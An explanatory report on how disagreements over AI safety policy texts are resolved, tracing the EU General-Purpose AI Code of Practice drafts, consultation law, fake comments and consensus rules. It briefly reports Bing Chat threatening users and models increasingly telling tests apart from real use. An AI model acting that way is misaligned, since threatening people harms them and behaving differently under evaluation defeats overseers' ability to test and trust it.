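# How disagreements over AI safety policy proposals are decided: evidence grading, voting and consensus

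## Policy texts, objections and the ways to decide between them

A policy text is a draft whose exact wording will bind or guide what people do, such as a technical standard, a code of practice, a regulation or a company's own safety policy. Drafters usually share the text before it takes effect, and some readers object. An objection is a stated reason why all or part of the text should not go forward as it stands. To decide which objections will change the wording, some organisations count votes, while others negotiate until no important party still opposes the draft. They can also grade the evidence behind each objection, regardless of how many people support it.

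In AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, a decision about a policy text can depend on one word. In a standard, "shall" creates a requirement, while "should" only makes a recommendation. An objector who gets "shall" changed to "should" removes the duty, even if the rest of the sentence stays the same.

### Who writes policy texts

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, brings together people from industry, universities and non-governmental organisations. EN 18286:2026 is the committee's first standard supporting the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for quality management, meaning how a provider of AI systems governs its work, controls a system over its life and documents what it did.

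European standards are voluntary, but EN 18286 has legal weight because the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, which made it a "harmonised standard". Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the effect to 14 October 2026. A provider of a high-risk system (one used in hiring or policing, say) that follows the standard is now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the AI Act, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. A provider that doesn't follow the standard can still comply, but must show this another way. How a technical committee resolves a dispute over one clause can therefore determine what a company has to do in practice to comply with the law.

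Public authorities write regulations themselves and also commission texts from others. Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers of models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots, a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The experts presented their third draft on 11 March 2025 and planned to use stakeholders' feedback to finish the text, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). About 1,000 participants contributed to that draft, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

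AI companies also write rules for themselves. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025 ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). Each framework explains how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve, often through measures, such as restricted access, that apply once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

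### Four kinds of objection

The third draft of the EU code drew objections of every kind, so it makes a convenient source of examples.

A factual objection is one that evidence could in principle confirm or refute. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a comment in the German parliament's lobby register, includes the claim that few outside experts are able to assess the large-scale risks of a model. One could go and count them. (People would argue over who qualifies, but the count would still tell the drafters something.)

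A value objection concerns what matters, or who should bear a burden. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the draft had moved away from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights. Anyone can check in the draft how much it obliged developers to disclose, but more studies would not settle how much openness developers owe the public.

A legal objection is that the text conflicts with the law it is supposed to implement, or goes beyond it. The code's third draft asked developers to report "near-misses" as well as actual incidents, and *Key Considerations* argues that the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents. Finally, a drafting objection concerns the text's wording or arrangement, not its aim. The same comment proposes merging four of the code's commitments on assessing and reducing risk because they overlap.

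Real comments usually combine more than one kind of objection. *Key Considerations* does this in a paragraph on external assessment, the requirement that someone outside the company examine a model's risks. It first makes the legal point that the AI Act obliges developers to assess risks but prescribes no single method, and that Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows internal or external testing. It then makes three factual claims: the science of evaluating AI is young, assessors are scarce, and the criteria for judging whether an external test is valid are still being developed. Finally, it argues that compulsory external assessment would use up some of the limited resources for risk management without clear benefit, which is partly a prediction and partly a view about what is worth spending those resources on.

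A proposed rewording of the code would make external assessment optional. The code would encourage external assessment before a model's release only when the model adds risk compared with existing ones, the developer lacks the expertise to assess that risk, and qualified assessors are available.

If a drafter files all this under "legal" and answers it with one line about Recital 114, the shortage of assessors goes unanswered. If a hundred new assessors qualify next year, the factual complaint weakens but the legal one does not change. One comment may need three or four replies, and a procedure that permits only "accepted" or "rejected" will leave some of them out.

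### The parts of a procedure

Anyone deciding between objections, even informally, has to settle who may object, how to record and weigh the objections, what rule to use for the decision, what reasons to give the objectors, and whether they can appeal.

The right to comment is often wider than the right to decide. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any stakeholder in a member country can comment on a draft European standard during a stage called the Enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards organisation. Only the countries can vote, and Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reported that they had from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 to vote and comment on the draft of EN 18286. Another 17 partner and liaison organisations, including the trade union confederation, could also comment.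 For the EU code, commenting depended on membership. Working group participants and plenary observers sent their views by survey until 30 March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

How objections are recorded shapes the result. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports an open letter in which twelve digital associations called the code's reporting duties too cumbersome. A clerk who counts documents would record one objection, one who counts signatories would record twelve, and one who counts arguments might record two or three. Each method is defensible, but a decision-maker who looks only at the tally would get a different impression of the letter from each.

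The people in charge then have to weigh the recorded objections. They can consider how many people object, the objector's standing, the evidence, or how bad the outcome would be if the objector were right. Evidence is the hardest to use consistently, because fields disagree about what counts and AI policy has not yet settled on a standard. In Stanford HAI's interview *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), the researcher Rishi Bommasani points out that health policy may rely on randomised trials while economic policy may accept forecasts.

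The decision rule turns all this into adoption, change or rejection. Three rules come up again and again:

- **Consensus** is, roughly, general agreement with no important interest still firmly opposed on a substantial issue; it need not be unanimous. The work lies in finding wording that the objectors can live with. One determined objector may therefore count for more than many mild supporters.
- **Voting** fixes in advance who has a vote and what share must approve. At ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a committee first seeks consensus, and the draft standard then needs approval from at least 75% of the national member bodies that cast a vote.
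- **Evidence-graded scoring** weighs an objection by the quality of the evidence behind it and the size of the effect it claims, however many people raise it. The scorer has to keep two things apart: how sure anyone can be of an estimate, and how likely the harm is. Weak evidence of a danger does not show that the danger is small.

Objectors also need to know what happened to their points, and when. In October 2025 the European standards bodies, under pressure to deliver their AI standards faster, adopted an exceptional measure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft did well enough at the Enquiry to skip the later Formal Vote, the bodies would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. An objector could therefore persuade the committee and still see the first edition published unchanged.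 The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the EU's administration, has also asked for more openness, as reported in its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

Finally, the ISO/IEC directives, the rulebook that ISO shares with its electrical counterpart, the IEC, allow appeals against decisions at several stages, from the proposal to start work to the final draft. ISO/IEC (2024), the edition for the two bodies' joint committee on information technology, has separate procedures for appeals against a technical committee and against the management board above it.

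### Why evidence on AI safety is often thin

Factual objections often come without good data, which makes it harder to decide between a policy text and the objections to it. The lack of data has little to do with how diligent the objectors are.

Some of the harms are rare or have not happened yet, so researchers can't assess them by counting cases. A record without accidents can also mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped engineers to discount the safety warnings before the tenth. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers studying risks from future AI capabilities depend on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

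AI systems also change faster than the rules, since major legislation takes years and the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Some rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model runs, which the threshold does not measure. Pre-release tests also don't reliably predict what a model will do after release, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

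AI developers hold much of the existing evidence. They know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but they publish only part of this. Casper and colleagues complain that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes. An outside objector may therefore be unable to prove a point that an engineer at the company could check in an afternoon. People also disagree about how much evidence a rule should need under these conditions.

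### An invented clause and its 100 submissions

Procedures are easier to compare when they all have to decide the same case. The clause below is invented, and so are the submissions on it:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall give an independent evaluator 30 days' access.

The Future of Life Institute's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) called for the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies found the draft code's external risk assessments "burdensome".

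Imagine that the drafters receive 100 submissions, each making a single point. Thirty support the clause. The other seventy object, on three grounds:

| Objection | Submissions | Evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| The clause delays small developers | 60 | Cost surveys exist |
| Current tests predict real harm poorly | 8 | Several indirect studies |
| Access raises the risk of model theft | 2 | No incident data; severe if true |

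A real group similar to the sixty is ACT | The App Association, a trade group that worried the EU code would sideline small and medium-sized firms. Their objection is partly factual, since researchers can survey firms about what a month's wait would cost them. Whether small firms should bear that cost for public safety is a question of value, which the surveys do not address.

The eight doubt that the clause would achieve much. Their studies are indirect, meaning that they measured something related to the question rather than the question itself. Bengio and colleagues describe a real study of this kind. Language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. This is a good reason to suspect that tests miss problems, but the study didn't measure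 how much an independent evaluator would miss in 30 days with a frontier model.

The remaining two fear that someone will copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. A thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards. How much the clause adds to this risk depends partly on what "access" means. An evaluator who only sends questions to the model has much less worth stealing than one who receives the weights. The clause sets the number of days but doesn't specify which kind of access it requires.

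## How public consultations sort comments and answer them

In a public consultation, the body drafting a policy publishes the draft and invites comments, but makes the final decision itself. Commenters have no vote and can change the text only by persuading the drafters, so the rules mostly concern what the drafters must read, consider and explain afterwards.

### From submission to recorded answer

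In this hypothetical example, a government department is consulting on the invented clause about 30 days' access. Two submissions warn of model theft, and the example follows one of them.

An official first logs each comment with a number, the date, the sender's name and the part of the draft it concerns. For the first draft of the EU's code of practice, the form in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) had two types of question about each measure, one of them an opinion rating. A form like this links every comment to a specific part of the draft, which helps the drafters, but someone who objects to the whole approach may have to repeat the point under every heading.

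Next the official looks for duplicates. Software can flag identical or nearly identical submissions, and a careful official keeps one copy and notes how many people sent it. The theft warning has no duplicates, so it stays as it is.

Grouping by issue takes the most judgement. The official splits each submission into separate points and files each one under a heading. If the official files the theft warning under "confidentiality", next to worries about trade secrets, the drafters will probably answer it by promising non-disclosure agreements, which bind only the people who sign them and so wouldn't stop a thief.

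The drafters then write one response for each heading, saying whether they accept the point, accept part of it or reject it, and why. For theft, they might accept part of the point and explain that evaluators will work on the developer's premises and won't receive the weights. They then change the clause to "30 days' access on the developer's premises" and record which heading led to the change, so the sender can look up how the drafters dealt with the warning. In practice, many consultations end with a short summary of responses and a new text, and the sender has to guess the steps in between.

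### Three ways to count the same pile

Now suppose that 45 of the 60 submissions about delay are copies of one letter, which a trade association wrote and its members signed. The other 15 senders wrote their own, as did everyone else. The department can count the pile in three ways:

| Unit counted | Support | Delay | Poor tests | Theft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 30 | 60 | 8 | 2 |
| Distinct submissions | 30 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
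| Issues raised against the clause | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clause loses 70 to 30 if each person is counted, but wins 30 to 26 if only distinct submissions are counted, because the 45 copies then count as one. Counting issues produces no winner, only three objections that need answers.

The copies still carry some information. If all 45 signatories are small developers, the department learns something about how many firms the clause would affect, and that many of them cared enough to sign. The copies add no evidence about how long the delay would be, because they all make the same argument.

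Counting issues also has a weakness, because the number depends on who sorts the comments. An official could split "delay" into the cost of waiting and the head start lost to bigger rivals, and get four issues instead of three. This does little harm as long as each issue gets a reply and nobody treats the number of issues as a score.

### When officials must answer

US federal law contains the best-known duty to answer comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to issue a binding regulation normally has to publish its proposal, let the public comment, consider the comments, and publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Act doesn't mention replies, but courts derived a duty to reply from the duty to consider comments. The Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must respond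 to significant comments.

In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington treated a comment as significant if it raised a relevant point that, if true, would require a change in the proposed rule. The number of people making the point does not matter, so a single letter can be significant even if 45 copies of a weaker one are not. If an agency ignores a significant comment, a court may block or overturn its rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put on hold a federal plan against smog that drifts across state lines. Commenters had asked whether the plan's emission limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the Court thought the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer.

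The 1977 decision also exempts agencies from replying to comments that are purely speculative and don't disclose their factual or policy basis. The two people worried about theft have no incident data, so the agency might not answer if they write only "this could leak". Objectors don't need a study, but they do need an argument that someone can check. These two would do better to describe a possible route, such as an attacker using an evaluator's account to reach the weights, and to point to thefts of comparable secrets.

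The duty to answer comments covers only part of AI policy. It applies to binding rules issued by federal agencies, and the Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretive rules, general statements of policy, and subjects such as military affairs, grants and contracts. Agencies can also skip the comment stage for good cause. Congress doesn't have to answer comments on its bills, and a company doesn't have to answer comments on a safety policy it drafts for itself.

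British courts require less of an authority's reply to comments but apply their rules to more kinds of decision. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a case about school closures, the High Court accepted four requirements for a proper consultation. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The Supreme Court endorsed these requirements in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014).

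Conscientious consideration requires an open mind and a fair picture of the responses. A minister can rely on a summary by officials, but not on one that leaves out an important objection. The public body doesn't have to reply to each point. British law contains no general duty to consult; the duty comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice. A public body that consults voluntarily must still do so properly. These rules don't apply to Parliament when it passes an Act.

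For the invented clause, a US agency would have to answer the objections about delay and poor tests, and also the objection about theft if the objectors explained it well enough. A British department would have to consider all three, but could deal with theft in one line of a summary. Either could then adopt the clause unchanged, because both duties apply to the authority's reasoning and leave the decision to the authority.

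Neither duty applied to the EU code. Article 56 of the AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to invite developers and national authorities to help draw up codes. Civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The article gives none of them a right to a reply.

### Copied, false and machine-written comments

The US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments when it consulted in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. The New York Attorney General's office found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million of these in favour of repeal, many under the names of real people who had not agreed. Most of the fake comments opposing repeal came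 from one college student using a computer program.

Removing duplicates has caught many fake comments, because they were written from templates. Fake comments written by language models are harder to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 computer-written comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. These were more than half of the comments received, and volunteers who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

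In a more recent case, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in part of Southern California, voted 7 to 5 in June 2025 against rules to phase down gas-fired furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that more than 20,000 of the comments against the rules had come through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the named senders, at least three said they hadn't written. This doesn't show that most of the comments were fake, or that they decided the vote, since the rules had many other opponents.

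Machine authorship is a poor reason to ignore a comment, since a small firm without a lawyer may use a chatbot to describe a real problem in regulators' language. A false name is a more serious problem because it misrepresents who is affected and how many there are.

If a language model had reworded each of the 45 copied letters about the invented clause, a simple text comparison would find 60 distinct submissions on delay, and the clause would lose again by the second count. The list of issues would stay the same, so mass letters are less of a problem for a drafter who works from issues. But a campaigner could have a model write 500 different objections, each plausible enough to deserve a reply, and take up the time of the people who have to answer them.

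### Letting software sort the responses

Governments have also started to use language models to process the comments they receive. The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort free-text answers. The model drafts a list of themes from the responses, officials edit the list, the model assigns each response to one or more themes, and officials check the result.

The Scottish Government used it in 2025 on a consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers, which had drawn more than 2,000 responses. Compared with the officials' own sorting, Consult achieved an F1 score of 0.76. The score combines precision (the share of the tool's labels that were right) with recall (the share of the right labels that the tool found):

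F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement. If precision and recall were both 0.76, about one in four of the labels the tool applied would differ from the officials' labels, and the tool would miss about one in four of the labels the officials applied. Officials also disagree among themselves about where a comment belongs. The government reported that the differences between the tool and the officials barely affected the ranking of themes. For a review of the water industry in England and Wales, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking them.

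If the aim is to answer every serious objection, preserving the ranking of themes is the wrong goal, because an objection raised in only a few submissions is more likely to be missed entirely. Suppose that Consult sorted the submissions on the invented clause with a recall of 0.76 and independent errors. It would have about a 6% chance (0.24 × 0.24) of missing both submissions about theft, but only roughly a one in 90,000 chance of missing all eight about poor tests. But the errors may not be independent. If both letters about theft described the danger in the same unusual way, Consult could miss them for the same reason, and the risk would be closer to 24%. The theme could also be missing from the list, in which case accurate labelling would not help.

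Officials can reduce that risk by reading everything the tool leaves without a theme and a random sample of the rest. Two stray submissions among 100 are easy enough to find this way, but two among 50,000 are hard to find unless someone searches for the subject by name.

### Thirteen people with the pen

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice went through several rounds of comments, but its participants never voted on it. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's page on the drafting process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, assessment of "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, technical measures against those risks, and governance inside AI companies.

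Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the groups and wrote the text. The AI Office selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and sought a balance of gender and geography. Yoshua Bengio, who led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical measures.

The chairs worked quickly. The AI Office received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the chairs' count in Digital Watch's copy of the third draft. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had two weeks to comment. The chairs then had three weeks to deal with the 354 submissions, about 17 a day, and rewrite the code before the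 second draft came out on 19 December. They had eight weeks between the next comment deadline and the third draft of 11 March 2025.

Participants could also speak at working group meetings and answer the chairs' questions in polls, as the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) explains. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, thought the feedback was making the drafts more specific and coherent, but his *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the timetable an "insane schedule".

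In the second and third drafts, the chairs added notes under many of the commitments, explaining what had changed and which complaints had led to it. Some of these notes let a reader trace a comment to a specific change in the text. For example, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required developers to keep their records on serious incidents for at least 12 months. Commenters found this too short, and the third draft raised it to 36 months, as the note reproduced by Digital Watch explains. The chairs also dropped part of the duty for developers to check their own compliance every six months, after developers complained that it would create paperwork without making anyone safer.

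The notes grouped objectors as "providers", "some stakeholders" or "many respondents", without names and mostly without numbers. The chairs had warned in the second draft that they might not have got to the passages that stayed the same, so an objector whose point didn't come up couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it or not yet considered it.

### External assessment, draft by draft

The code's closest match to the invented clause is the requirement that outsiders assess a model before its release. The chairs reported that, in response to the first version, some people wanted stricter requirements while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary.

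In the European Commission's second draft, the chairs proposed a compromise. A developer would need an external assessor for a particular risk if it couldn't show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no assessor, it could use its own staff and explain why.

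The note under this measure is one of the fullest in the draft. Developers had argued that there were still too few assessors, that assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become a system of approval before release. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing. The chairs responded to the concern about approval by pointing out that the developer's report was due only when the model came out and that the developer could disagree with the assessor's recommendations. The fallback dealt with the shortage of assessors.

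The third draft made external assessment the default for every systemic risk that a developer identified, unless the model was derived from one that had already passed or was demonstrably as safe as one on the market. A developer that found no assessor had to count the missing assessment as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data policy, thought the code as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but welcomed the change to external assessment because developers would find it harder to exempt themselves from it.

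The chairs carefully explained the concessions to developers in their note. They had added a grace period until November 2025 because participants still worried about the shortage of assessors. Developers could turn down an assessor who wouldn't protect trade secrets, even if that left them with none. The chairs wrote much less about why outside assessment had become the default. They described the clearer exemptions but didn't explain why the argument for a voluntary commitment had failed.

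The think tank interface wanted to go further. Its *Position Statement* recommended third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only if a developer had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. The final text of July 2025 came close to this. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), developers must use independent external evaluators unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" or they fail to appoint anyone despite an early search. The chapter's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days, or four weeks, up from two weeks in the third draft.

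A comment may have changed that number, but many people commented on the same passage. The chairs' statement at the front of the final chapter mentions "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but doesn't discuss each change. The developers' proposal to make external assessment optional did not succeed.

The final text also contains a partial answer to each of the three objections to the invented clause. Small and medium-sized developers can ask the AI Office for support. Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, which includes showing that the results hold outside the test. Developers that give evaluators deeper access must consider the risk to the model's security and protect against it. The drafters gave at least 20 business days, close to the invented clause's 30 days, as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations, but didn't make it a fixed requirement.

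### A risk that moved down the list

The chairs explained their change on discrimination less fully. The code separates risks that every developer of the most advanced models must assess from risks that a developer may have to consider. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination on the mandatory list. The third draft removed it and gave "risk to non-discrimination" as an example in the weaker category. Developers had to consider a risk in that category only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

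The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft had asked for this change in identical wording. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) presents the change as a win for the two companies. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 complained that developers would now decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

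The timing supports the campaigners, but the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is another possible explanation. It covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas quite simple software can discriminate against job applicants. The chairs wrote that they had narrowed the list to fit this definition. They added that some of the removed risks were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and digital services, dealt with them better.

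So the chairs gave a general reason, but the note doesn't mention discrimination or explain why the other laws would be enough to address it. It's also unclear how consistently the chairs applied that reason, because harmful manipulation stayed on the mandatory list even though another part of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems.

The final text partly restored discrimination. The four mandatory risks are still loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But developers must now also list other possible risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, and analyse which of them are systemic. A developer can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk, but only after doing this analysis.

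### Who got to talk to the drafters

The campaigners complained more broadly about access to the chairs. Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, which the roughly 350 other organisations couldn't attend. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those reportedly invited.

In the ordinary meetings, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, participants submitted questions in advance through an online platform, Slido, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or send comments during the meeting. This brought a headcount into a process that was supposed to run on reasons: a question that two people care about, like the one on theft, would have had little chance of reaching the top ten. (Written comments didn't have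 this problem.)

The Commission had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone, but the campaigners' sources said participants never received them. If so, other participants couldn't rebut the arguments the chairs heard there. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) likewise calls the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

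The Commission had hired three outside organisations, Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the AI Office. Insiders told the campaigners that these contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. All three had links to large technology companies, for example as business partners or through paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such links are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem from a democratic point of view. The campaigners didn't show that anyone had distorted a summary.

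The Commission rejected the charge. According to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own description of the process, in which developers, as the code's main addressees, were invited to dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary. Their role is a decent reason to hear them separately, since they know what is technically feasible and would have to carry out the measures, but it justifies unequal access and doesn't show that access was equal.

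Google also complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which was true by number of organisations. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government wrote to the Commission opposing the code.

The complaints about access grew sharper towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in June that a few leading US companies had been given separate meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. Their opinion piece doesn't document the meetings. If they are right, only a handful of the companies that the code would cover could comment in the last round.

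### Who signed, and what followed

Because the code is voluntary, these companies could also refuse to sign it, an option no other commenter had. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign, and Nemitz and Oueslati argue that companies used the threat of refusing to get a weaker text. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" without the big developers' signatures, and that the drafters therefore had to give them enough to get them to sign. Legally, the Commission could instead have made the code generally valid through an implementing act, with or without signatures.

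The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. A day later, Meta, Google and OpenAI had still not committed to it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* (2025). Google, Amazon and Microsoft then signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

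The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed the code as an adequate way to comply with the obligations it covers, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Those obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025.

In their closing statement, the chairs asked the Commission to review the safety chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with comments from stakeholders and independent experts. A two-year cycle would put the first review in the summer of 2027. The chairs also wanted a way to make immediate emergency changes in rare cases. In the third draft, they had described the code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies would write that standard, so the objectors would have to deal with committees that work by consensus and national members that vote.

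## Deciding by consensus

The chairs of the EU code could end an argument by choosing a wording and explaining it afterwards, but the members of a standards committee have to reach consensus on the text. *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a 2017 guidance note from the European standards body CEN, defines consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition" on "substantial issues" by "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, so even a large majority hasn't reached consensus if it ignored the minority.

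CEN defines unanimity more simply, as the absence of negative votes. A draft can have consensus without unanimity if one country votes against it over a minor point. It can also be unanimous without consensus if every country votes yes but an important interest that takes part without a vote, such as the trade unions, keeps up a serious objection.

### The vague words in the definition

Under the ISO/IEC directives, opposition is "sustained" if an important interest has voiced it in meetings with minutes, maintains it, and can't reconcile it with the committee's position. The committee's leaders must then try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but they don't have to succeed, and sustained opposition is not a veto.

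CEN's note doesn't define a "substantial" issue. A workable test is whether the change would alter what somebody has to do. In the invented clause about 30 days' access, specifying whether the evaluator receives the model's weights would alter that a great deal, while replacing "evaluator" with "assessor" probably wouldn't alter it at all.

The phrase "important part of the concerned interests" is the hardest to interpret. CEN lists industry, other economic players, authorities and civil society as interests, but an interest could be important because it has many members, controls the market, or would suffer most if the text were wrong. The directives leave the committee's leaders to decide this case by case. If the two people who worry about model theft were independent security researchers, a leader might treat them as two individuals and carry on. The same leader would almost certainly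 stop and negotiate if they made the same argument as employees of the two largest AI developers.

Different people judge consensus at different stages of a draft. In a working group, the convenor decides whether there is consensus, with the group's agreement. Later, CEN measures it by counting national votes. Before voting, each country's standards organisation should balance the views of interested parties at home, and abstain if those parties can't agree.

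### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, uses a looser rule called rough consensus. The IETF has no members, so nobody could draw up a list of voters. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) sets out how the rule should work. The IETF approved it as a statement of principles, not as a binding procedure. Resnick thought chairs too often let the majority win without considering the minority's concerns.

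Suppose a group has to choose between two data formats, A and B. Resnick recommends that the chair ask, "Can anyone not live with choice A?" People who merely prefer B don't need to object. Anyone who can't live with A has to explain why, and the group examines the reason. If the chair instead asks whether everyone is happy with A, several people will object, and even more might object to B. The group will then seem stuck, although many of its members may have only a mild preference.

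The group has ordinary consensus if it agrees with the objector and changes the text, or if the objector hears the replies and decides that the problem is tolerable. The consensus is rough if the group accepts that the flaw is real but thinks it isn't worth fixing, and the objector still disagrees. The chair can then let the text go forward, provided that the group has properly considered the objection and somebody explains to the objector why the text won't change.

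Because the chair looks for unanswered objections, the number of people on each side can be misleading. In one of Resnick's examples, a few participants warn that a new protocol will congest the network and has no way to back off when it does. A hundred people then write that the document is ready, but there is still no rough consensus because nobody has addressed the warning.

Resnick's opposite example is harder to accept. He thinks a chair may find rough consensus for a text with five people for it and a hundred against. Half a dozen experts have written a protocol, and one wants to replace an algorithm in it with a more elegant one. The others answer that the current algorithm is well understood, widely used and good enough, even on the objector's own hardware. The objector then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, and they all write in to support the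 elegant algorithm. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no answer. If one of them had shown that the old algorithm failed on common hardware, the group would have had to reopen the question.

A US agency also has to answer a significant comment no matter how many people sent it. A court enforces that duty after the agency has issued the rule, whereas an IETF chair should hold the draft back until the group has an answer to the objection.

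Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option to get a first impression of the room. Hums are hard to count, which is partly deliberate, since it reminds everyone that they aren't voting. The chair uses the hum to decide where to start the discussion. IETF guidelines from 1998 had encouraged people to think in percentages by stating that 51% of a group is too little for rough consensus and 99% is more than enough. Resnick rejects the idea that a percentage can determine whether a group has reached rough consensus.

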